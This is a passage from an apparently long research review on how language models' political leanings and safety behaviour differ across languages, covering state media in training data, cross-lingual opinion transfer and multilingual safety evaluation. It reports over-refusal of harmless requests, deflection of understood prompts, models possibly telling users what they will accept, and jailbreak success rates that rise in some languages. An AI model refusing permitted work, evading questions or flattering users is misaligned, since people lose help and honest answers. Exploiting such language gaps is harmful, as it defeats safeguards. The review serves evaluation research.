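The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their official language's speakers, so that local media would probably supply much of the political text in that language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English, using about 134 prompts per country. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

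For countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country and its government than answers in English. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were more critical. In a later version of the test, described in a Good Authority article, GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries.

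Several checks support the result. The pattern mostly disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more positive about every country in those languages. The pattern also held with five other measures of media freedom. It held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and when Chinese did, for every model except Claude Sonnet. It was much weaker, though, for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

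But countries with less press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have little web text, and the published checks do not control for the amount or noise of text. A model that is weak in Turkmen might give a vague answer that omits well-known criticisms, which a judge could rate as more favourable. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the least free group also includes India, Turkey and Vietnam, whose languages have far more text.

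The table separates the experiments from the observations.

| Study | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching CulturaX with state media | 1.64% of Chinese documents match | Direct observation of a public corpus |
| 2. Completing state-media phrases | 3% to almost 10% memorised | Indirect sign of what companies trained on |
| 3. Further pretraining of Llama 2 | More favourable in almost 80% of comparisons | Experiment that changes the training text |
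| 4. Same questions in two languages | Annotators chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time | Experiment that changes only the prompt language |
| 5. Real users' questions | Chinese answers more favourable in every model | Same design as study 4 |
| 6. Comparison of 37 countries | Less press freedom goes with more favourable answers | Correlation between countries |

Studies 4 and 5 show that the prompt language changes the answer, but not why. Study 3 shows that state media can cause such a change in a small model. No experiment connects the two by changing the training text of a commercial model. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training text best explains all six together.

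### Other explanations for the difference

Chinese political writing may have a more positive tone than English writing. The near-even results for questions about other countries count against this, unless the positive tone is limited to writing about China. English text about China could also be unusually critical, and the difference would then come partly from the English answers. The tests with Spanish address this possibility for the 37 countries, but not for the comparison between Chinese and English answers about China.

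Another possibility is that a model adapts to its audience. It might infer from the language that the user lives in China and give the answer it predicts that user will accept. The questions about other countries cannot rule this out, since a model might predict that a Chinese user cares more about criticism of China than of Germany. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the language fixed and changing what the prompt includes about the user, such as by stating that the user grew up in Taipei. Even if models do adapt, a controlled press could still shape what they learn about an audience's beliefs.

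A smaller test by Waight and colleagues on childhood vaccination shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Health ministries publish standard schedules, so the team asked three models in 56 languages when a child should receive each dose. The models gave the American schedule most often, between 65 and 78 percent of the time. In countries whose schedule differs from the American one, the models were more likely to give the correct local answer if few people outside the country spoke its language. The researchers take this as evidence that an institution can influence answers by dominating the text on a subject in its language. But someone who asks in Danish probably lives in Denmark, so a model that guessed the user's location would give the same answers.

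Developers may also have deliberately trained a model to take a political line, as seems plausible for some Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the team's questions, in English as well as Chinese. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared that model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news, asked in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. It found differences between the models and between the languages, so the choice of developer and language can both matter.

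American companies have no obvious reason to make their models praise the Communist Party in Chinese. But they could produce the gap between languages by accident if they trained models to give balanced political answers mainly in English and that training carried over poorly. More capable models should then show a smaller gap, since they usually transfer skills between languages better. Claude Opus and GPT-4o instead had larger gaps than Claude Sonnet and GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence against the accidental explanation, because the models differ in more than ability and their developers do not disclose how they trained them.

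Research on open models offers more direct evidence about when political positions arise. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three mostly English models whose text does not overlap. They used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5.4 percent of pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5 percent of post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.6 in pretraining and between 4.5 and 6.3 in post-training.

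The team then measured positions on eight policy issues, such as immigration and the welfare state. For the training text, the score on each issue was (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents supporting a policy and *O* the number opposing it. With 80 supporting and 20 opposing, the score is 0.6. For the models, the score came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting guides, each presented in 72 versions and answered 30 times per version. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, and most base models already showed the same pattern before post-training.

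This makes it harder to attribute political positions to post-training alone. However, Ceron and colleagues observed the correlation without changing any training text. Documents in the different pretraining datasets took very similar positions, so the study cannot show whether a model trained on very different opinions would answer differently. The team also removed text in other languages. The results support the claim that models absorb political positions from pretraining, but they do not show what happens when one government controls the text in a language.

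### State media in 136 countries

Most governments, unlike China's, do not leave scripts that researchers can trace, but researchers can still count pages from state-run outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* for FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. They listed the websites of state media outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used the State Media Monitor database to classify each outlet as controlled by a government or editorially independent.

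The table gives figures for some of the languages with the highest shares. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
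| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Hausa and Khmer have nearly the same share of state media, but most of the Hausa state-media pages come from independent broadcasters and most of the Khmer ones from controlled broadcasters. Even the share of controlled media does not show which government's account dominates. The database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, as controlled in 2025, so the controlled pages in a language may come from the outlets of rival governments.

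State media make up 0.2 percent of Chinese pages in FineWeb2, far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. Besides using a different corpus, Li's team counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites. Li's figures may therefore greatly understate how far state media text has spread, especially in languages with many other websites that could copy it.

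In English, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share of state media.

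The team tested what happens when software retrieves these articles and gives them to a model along with a question. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the software retrieved only articles from the country associated with the prompt language, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with articles that outlets had published in English for foreign readers. Models can therefore adopt a government's position from fluent articles in the prompt. The team did not train any models on the articles, however, so the test shows little about how much models retain from them in pretraining.

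### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Clean text can give opposing accounts of the same event, as it does in Russian and Ukrainian state media. In the English articles that Li and colleagues examined, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. The sample had about 216,000 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones.

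Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested whether current models answer questions about the war differently across languages. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to score their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, and repeated this ten times, for a total of 67,200 scores. He then subtracted the average pro-Ukrainian score from the average pro-Russian score to get a balance between −100 and 100. For instance, averages of 20 for the Russian side and 70 for the Ukrainian side give a balance of −50.

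The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. Chupilkin also averaged the results for each country's official languages and compared them with measures of foreign policy and public opinion. More pro-Russian balances went with more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and less support for Ukraine in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Countries with more pro-Ukrainian balances tended to give more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

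Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging may have entered the training text in many languages, but does not trace any of it. We would also expect the correlations with public opinion if models adapted to their audience, or if web text reflected what people in each country already thought.

Scarce text could also produce part of the pattern. A model that could not tell the statements apart would agree equally with both sides, giving a balance of zero, which is more pro-Russian than the result for any of the 112 languages. Sango has very little web text, so its score may reflect poor understanding more than Russian influence. The Central African Republic has the most pro-Russian score of any country, at −38.3. If that is the average of Sango and French, its two official languages, French would have a balance of about −49, close to the worldwide average of −47.9. The link with aid might have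 a similar cause, since richer countries can afford to give more and also tend to have languages with more text.

The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is harder to explain by poor understanding, because both languages have plenty of text. It does not fit a simple account of state control either. Russian is only about 3 points more pro-Russian than the average country, while Ukrainian is almost 23 points more pro-Ukrainian, even though Ukraine, the invaded country, has a freer press than Russia. Text can be one-sided because a government controls it or because most of its writers agree, and a model trained on it may learn the same position in either case.

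## The view that a model holds one set of opinions in every language

Chupilkin's three models sided with Ukraine in all 112 languages, including Russian. Someone who doubts that uneven training text matters could treat this agreement as the main finding and the differences in degree as a detail. On this view, a model forms one set of opinions from all its training text and expresses them in whatever language the user writes. A Swahili corpus full of scripture, or a Khmer one full of government news, would then hardly affect the model's politics in those languages, because the model would have learned its opinions mainly from English, the largest source of its training text.

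Models share some representations and skills across languages, which could plausibly lead them to hold the same opinions in each. In its middle layers, Llama 3.1 represents a request in Swahili much as it represents the same request in English, and refusals learned in one language often carry over to others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models to reason in one of eleven languages at a time and found that much of the improvement transferred to the others, although less of it reached Swahili and Telugu. There is also some evidence about values. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), English training in general helpfulness weakened the compassion that a model had learned in earlier training, while English training in coding left it largely intact. The same difference appeared on the 84 of 114 test questions that were in other languages.

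If political opinions work the same way, a model's answers should agree across languages apart from random variation. Changing its opinions in one language should also change them in the rest.

### The same statements in five European languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested both predictions on 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used the same 239 voting-guide statements as Ceron and colleagues, again with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version.

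A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no opinion to compare, so the team first ran six robustness tests. They checked whether the 30 answers leaned clearly one way, and whether the opinion stayed the same when they paraphrased the statement, reworded the instructions or swapped the answer options. They also checked whether the answer flipped when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite. Only six models passed more than half of the tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5.

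For these six, the team scored the answers on each policy from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) and used a regression to separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

Overall, the models' answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their English answers on a left-to-right scale. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Individually, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 showed significant differences between languages, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. Answers varied much more between models than between languages. Surveys show that people in these countries hold noticeably different political views, but the models' answers did not reproduce those differences.

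The study may have missed some differences. Its test within each model treats the answers in the five languages as unrelated samples, even though the statements are the same, so it can fail to detect small but consistent shifts. Some policy issues are also covered by few statements, such as migration, which has only 16. The robustness tests removed all four bilingual models, each built for English and one other European language. These models might have been the most likely to express different opinions in different languages, though their unstable answers would have made this hard to establish.

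### Training on English manifestos

A model's opinions could also agree across languages by coincidence. The model might learn one set of opinions from French text and another from English text, and the two might match because the writers broadly agree or because the developer tuned both languages towards similar answers. To test this, Weeber and colleagues changed the models' opinions using only English text. A model's French answers should change too if the two languages share one set of opinions, and stay the same if each language has its own.

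The team took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences from English-language election manifestos in seven countries. They used direct preference optimisation to train Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to agree with the left-leaning sentences and disagree with the right-leaning ones. They also trained a second version of each model to do the opposite.

Opinions moved in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger because the models had started on the left. In Phi-3.5, no significant differences between languages appeared after training. In the right-trained Llama 3.1, the languages differed significantly on the welfare state but moved together on most other issues. This is strong evidence of transfer, since four separate sets of opinions would be unlikely to shift in step with the English one.

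The paper calls the original models "unaligned", meaning only that the team had not yet tuned them politically. All 15 had already been post-trained to follow instructions, and the team chose such models because base models would not keep to the answer format. The first experiment therefore cannot show whether pretraining alone produces the same opinions in every language. Differences between the French and English web text might have given the base models different opinions in the two languages, which post-training then reduced.

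All five languages also have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues expect that a model's opinions in a language with less text would be even less likely to differ from its English ones, but they did not test such a language. They also did not test whether training a model on political text in another language would shift its English opinions too. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state-coordinated media, its English answers shifted in the same direction as its Chinese ones but not as far, which suggests that transfer can be partial.

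The training and the main test used the same agree-or-disagree format, so the team also had the models write short opinion pieces on subjects such as privatisation. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-leaning pieces. But the published scores are averages for each model, so they do not show whether the writing shifted equally in every language.

### A model's neutral point in sixteen languages

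Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, studied free writing and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested whether a model asked to write neutrally takes the same position between the two sides of an issue in every language. The study covered 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages, from English and Chinese to Thai and Swahili, on 14 topics such as democracy, immigration and public transport.

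For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten on the same subject with no side requested. One prompt asks for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and supporting environmental policies. The neutral prompts replace "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then processes every passage. The team trains a small classifier to tell the ten passages for the position from the ten against it and applies it to the neutral ones. Each neutral passage gets the score

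s = 2p − 1

where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the passage belongs with those in favour. If p is 0.7, for example, the score is 0.4, which is somewhat towards the case for. The neutral point is the average over the ten passages. The team repeats this with three embedding models, puts their scores on a common scale and averages them.

The classifier handles text from only one model, language and topic, so the team does not have to decide what a centrist view of immigration would be in Thailand. But the neutral point therefore measures only where the neutral passages fall relative to the model's own arguments for and against. If the arguments against immigration were more extreme in Thai than in English, the neutral point could differ between the two languages even if the neutral passages were exact translations of each other.

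The team then divided the variance of the scores among its possible sources. The last column leaves out the variation within each combination of model, language and topic.

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | – |
| Language, with the same lean on every topic | 1.0% | 8% |
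| Language, with a lean that depends on the topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including its combinations with language and topic | 1.4% | 12% |

Language thus accounts for 62 percent of the systematic variance and the choice of model for 12 percent, whereas in Weeber's study the models differed far more than the languages. But language explains only about 7 percent of the total variance. Most of the total variance lies between the ten prompts, which ask about the same topic with different wording, genre and focus. Random sampling is not the main reason, because the share of variance within each combination barely changed, from 87.3 to 86.8 percent, when the team regenerated the neutral passages for five models with randomness turned off. Wording alone does not explain all of this variation either, since at most 45 percent of it is common to the models that received the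 same prompt. The rest must include each model's own reaction to a prompt and errors in the classifier's scores.

A single passage is therefore a poor guide to a model's position in any language, so the results rely on averages over sets of ten passages. The pattern of these averages across languages and topics is stable. When each set is split in half, the averages from the two halves have a correlation of 0.87.

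### Why eleven models might share a pattern

The models vary with language in similar ways. Amayuelas and colleagues averaged the results of ten of the models and used the average to predict how the eleventh's neutral point would vary by language on each topic. The mean correlation between prediction and result was 0.61, compared with about zero when they shuffled the languages. They estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without the noise from basing each average on only ten passages.

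Models from different companies would be expected to share this pattern if they were trained on similar web text. In that case, they would have learned what writers in each language tend to say about each topic. But the order of the languages is hard to explain this way. Neutral passages about democracy lean furthest in favour of it in Arabic and furthest against it in Japanese, while Chinese is close to the average. One of the widest gaps is between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport.

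The team looked for a cultural explanation in two ways. They first compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries about subjects such as religion and democracy. None of the 11 matched topics showed a significant correlation, although with only 16 languages the test could detect only strong ones. They then grouped the languages by how similar their neutral points were and compared the groups with Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. The match scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the median over 330 ways of running the comparison was 0.03. Spanish most closely resembled Russian, and Hindi resembled Swahili.

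Translation could instead explain the whole pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts from English once, as 1,770 short phrases, and every model received the same translations. If the Thai phrase for "gender policies" sounds more critical than the English one, all 11 models could lean the same way in Thai, and the test would show a shared effect of language.

The team checked the phrases with two other translation systems and a separate model as judge. The judge gave 88.9 percent of the phrases its top score for equivalence, and 124 were flagged by both kinds of check. Most of those were words that express a stance, such as "supporting" or "regarding". Swahili had the most flagged phrases.

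They also measured how far the neutral point moves when the prompt swaps one of the five neutral words for another. Changing that word moved it by 0.163 units, changing the language by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A second translation would therefore have to move it considerably more than a synonym does to explain the differences between languages. That is possible, because a new translation could change the name of the topic and the position as well as the word for "regarding". The researchers accept that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of their particular wording in that language.

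Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and their average ratings by topic correlated with the classifier's at between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations support the classifier's ranking of topics within a language, but they do not show that someone who reads both languages would notice the difference between the Greek and English passages.

### Political questionnaires in other languages

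Questionnaires give intermediate results. In the Political Compass, a popular online test, respondents rate their agreement with 62 propositions on a four-point scale. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave the test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each proposition, and found significant variation between languages.

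Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, also in 14 languages. They varied the instructions, answer format and other details over 300 combinations for each model. Changing the language often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, making it one of the most influential features of the test. The size of the shift did not seem to depend in any simple way on the amount of text in a language, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted positions about as much as French and German.

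The team also told the models to adopt political personas, such as a libertarian leftist or an authoritarian rightist. These instructions had much larger effects. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 on the economic axis as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of free markets. Changing the language usually left the personas in the same order, and Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models probably apply broadly the same political ideas in every language.

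However, the order of the personas is weak evidence for this, because a model that understands the word "Marxist" in Slovenian will answer like a Marxist when told to, whatever opinions it expresses by default. The small size of the shifts without a persona would be better evidence, although half a point could still be a large change on a particular proposition.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) found larger shifts in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The three Argentine economists gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each and without a persona. They then repeated the test with new machine translations of the Spanish and French questionnaires, and again with paraphrases in all three languages. The table shows how far each model's economic position in French was from its position in English.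 Positive numbers mean the model was further right in French, and an asterisk marks shifts that did not depend on a few questions.

| Model | Official questionnaires | New French translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78* | +5.63* | +2.59* |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | −1.92* | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72* | −1.63* | −3.06* |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 | −1.75* | −1.53 |

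Across both axes and all three language pairs, 12 of the 13 shifts that were reliable with the official questionnaires remained reliable with the new translations. Translation errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the differences, at least on this test. This also makes translation errors a somewhat less likely explanation for Amayuelas's results, though the prompts there are quite different.

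GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the official questionnaires, but the difference disappeared on paraphrased versions. A second political questionnaire also showed differences between languages, but in different models and sometimes in the opposite direction.

In a side experiment, the team asked the models to answer as followers of five Argentine political currents, including Peronists and libertarians. Qwen-2.5's answers had not differed reliably between languages on the official questionnaires, but they did under four of the five personas. Mistral Large's earlier shifts between languages did not reappear. A language therefore does not seem to shift a model's answers in one fixed direction, as it might if the model had absorbed the average politics of that language's speakers.

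Even so, all five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages, and all were on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. The differences mattered more for comparisons between models. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models on each axis, although some of those models were nearly tied.

### How both findings can hold

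The scores in *Clash of Languages* do not suggest that the conflict comes from the choice of languages, even though Weeber's five are culturally close and have plenty of text, while Amayuelas's 16 are far more varied. English, French, German and Spanish appear in both studies, and their neutral points are spread almost as widely as those of all 16 languages. The typical standard deviation within a topic is 0.26 for these four and 0.27 for all 16. On immigration, English and French are the furthest apart of the 16 languages.

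On immigration, healthcare and nationalism, the answers in English also lean furthest towards the case against. This could be due to American debates in the English web text, but it could equally be due to translation, since only the English prompts were not translated.

The form of the question probably explains more. A model can agree with the same statement about immigration in French and English, yet emphasise labour shortages when it writes an article in one language and border security when it writes in the other. An agree-or-disagree test would show no difference, but the neutral point might move. Wording matters even for closed questions. GPT-3.5 showed no general difference between French and English on Weeber's voting-guide statements, but its Political Compass score differed by almost five points between the two languages. Weeber's team averaged the model's answers over 72 versions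 of each statement, while the Compass test used only one version in each language, so quirks of phrasing had less chance to cancel out.

Averaging over topics also hides differences. In *Clash of Languages*, Japanese has a neutral point of −0.96 on democracy and 0.49 on AI regulation, but averages only −0.05 over the 14 topics. A single score per language would make Japanese look unremarkable. Weeber's overall left-to-right score has the same weakness, and their clearest difference, on environmental protection, appeared only when they looked at issues separately.

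The topic also affects whether the language or the model matters more. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) gave American and Chinese models 36,000 writing prompts on 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt language had the larger effect. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin was the better predictor. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked about tensions between the United States and China and found that the developer's country, the language and the issue mattered about equally. Every model leaned more towards China in Mandarin. A tendency to agree cannot explain this, because the study also posed each proposition in reverse.

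Some models are more consistent across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendum questions in four languages and found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four 97.9 percent of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50 percent of the time.

The transfer view is therefore most convincing for a model's broad political position. Even *Clash of Languages* offers some support for it: in all 16 languages, the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. The view is least convincing for particular subjects on which writers in one language say something distinctive, and China's sovereignty is the best-documented case. The amount of text in a language seems to matter little in either case. Opinions taught in English carried over to languages that make up a tiny share of some models' training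 text, while opinions on immigration still differed between languages with abundant text, such as English and French.

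## How much of the measured difference comes from the test

A faulty test can create a difference between languages or hide a real one. Translations may change the request, models may misunderstand it, automated judges may grade some languages badly, and questions may force a yes-or-no answer. These faults do not all push the result in the same direction, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

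Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran into most of these problems when it led a joint testing exercise with government bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Japanese, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). A third model judged each reply, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments. The tests are fairly old, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described the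 exercise in February 2025.

The human annotators found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. The rate was slightly lower in most languages than in English, and in all of them it was within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. When the annotators gave different labels to an English reply and its counterpart in another language, the replies differed in content more than 80 percent of the time. Inconsistent annotators therefore explain little of the gap. But a bad translation of a prompt can also make a model give a different reply.

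### Translated prompts

One English prompt in the exercise asked a model to forge handwriting. The Malay version mistranslated this as *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds much more innocent and so makes a refusal less likely. In another prompt, the translation changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo". The model declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word, so this refusal had nothing to do with safety.

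When translation softens a harmful request, whether the reply counts as harmful depends on which version of the prompt the judge uses. A judge using the Malay prompt will classify the reply as a harmless answer to a harmless question, but one comparing the reply with the English original may classify it as help with forgery.

Most multilingual benchmarks rely on some translation. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consist entirely of material that people wrote in the target language, while 25 mix native, translated or machine-generated text. One benchmark's developers stopped using ChatGPT as a translator because it refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. Another benchmark, LinguaSafe, reports errors in 71 percent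 of its Bengali translations and 36 percent of its Malay ones, which revision by models and people reduced to 12 and 3 percent.

To estimate how much translation matters, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million replies to 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The replies came from 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. The team analysed them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each configuration as a test-taker and each request as a question:

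P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ is an adjustment for the language. β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ and δ add up to 2, and β, γ and τ add up to 0. The chance of a safe reply is then 88 percent, and raising τ from 0 to 1 lowers it to 73 percent.

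A mistranslation affects one request in one language, so it should show up in τ. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Occasional errors therefore seem to have little effect on this benchmark's averages, but they could distort a comparison based on a few prompts. People translated these requests, so translation errors may have a larger effect on machine-translated tests. If a translator softened every request in a language by the same amount, the method would also miss it, because the change would go into γ instead of τ.

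Native speakers can catch such softening if they compare both the meaning and the force of each translated request with the original. Researchers can also repeat the test with a second, independent translation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did with the Political Compass.

Even an accurately translated test may hide differences in how models behave if nobody talks the way it is written. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, a benchmark on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 18 don't account for dialect or for mixing languages within a sentence.

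### Replies that miss the point

In one French test, the prompt told the model to avoid detailed talk about subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country. Annotators had to mark the reply as acceptable because it contained nothing about space travel. In Telugu, many of the replies counted as harmless were unrelated to the request.

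Counting such replies as safe makes a model look safer in the languages it understands worst. Some studies instead count everything except a clear refusal as a failure, which makes the model look more dangerous in those languages. Shen and colleagues avoided both errors by reporting a following rate alongside the harmful rate, and newer benchmarks make a similar distinction in their labels.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 adversarial prompts for each of ten countries, written in the country's main language, about local matters such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. A judge model counts an attack as successful if the reply gives harmful information or even partial help. It counts any other reply as a real refusal if it is relevant, and as "neutral safe" if it is irrelevant or incoherent. The three rates add up to 100 percent, so a model with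 an attack success rate of 10 percent might refuse 85 percent of requests and misunderstand 5 percent, or refuse 20 percent and misunderstand 70 percent.

For the ten leading models in the study, the neutral-safe rate was close to zero. For 27 models built for particular countries, it tended to be higher where attack success was lower (correlation −0.81). This is partly inevitable, because a rise in one rate leaves less room for the other. But seven of these local models had attack success rates below 35 percent, and four of the seven gave irrelevant replies more often than they refused. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had an attack success rate of 8.0 percent, yet it scored near chance on a general-knowledge test. Choi and colleagues also had to exclude 100 of its 450 replies for technical failures.

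XL-SafetyBench is less useful for comparing languages because its prompts differ between countries. Attacks on the leading models succeeded 57.0 percent of the time in Arabic, with prompts about the United Arab Emirates, and 34.5 percent in English, with prompts about the United States. That gap could come from the subjects or the attacks as easily as from the language.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) used matched prompts in English and seven African languages and classified the replies as harmful, refused or deflected (neither helping nor refusing). GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to about the same share of harmful prompts in English (39.9 percent) as in the African languages (38.1 percent). Its refusals fell from 56.3 percent in English to 17.8 percent in the African languages, which on its own would look like a large drop in safety, but deflected replies rose from 3.8 to 44.1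 percent.

A model can also deflect a prompt it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9 percent of the prompts in English, which it presumably understood, and 44.0 percent in the African languages. Poor comprehension could explain only the increase over English, and some of that increase may be evasion too.

Misunderstanding is mostly a problem in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined only harmless answers. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, real refusals made up 70.1 percent of these answers in English, but only 23.3 to 60.8 percent in six other languages. In larger and commercial models, the share was at least 70.4 percent in every language.

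Some surprising differences between languages remain after correcting for poor comprehension. In Zhang's study, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English, including all 16 that used Grok models. Across those 16, the unsafe rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. To check whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it understood less, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies. It found them in 2.2 percent. After correction, the unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any of the low-resource languages.

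Harmless requests offer a simpler check, because a model that understands them should answer them. TukaBench pairs a request for ways to cheat in online exams with a harmless one for ways to get an edge in them. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five systematically measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. One of the five, LinguaSafe, found that Claude was less likely to give harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous.

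### Automated judges

Few projects can pay people to read every reply, so another language model usually grades the replies. In the joint exercise, the judge model disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of cases) and Telugu (15.0 percent), followed by Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). Japanese has far more web text than Telugu, so the amount of text alone does not explain the judge's errors.

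The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Vij and colleagues give full counts for 400 Japanese prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime. The table below converts these counts into totals for each model.

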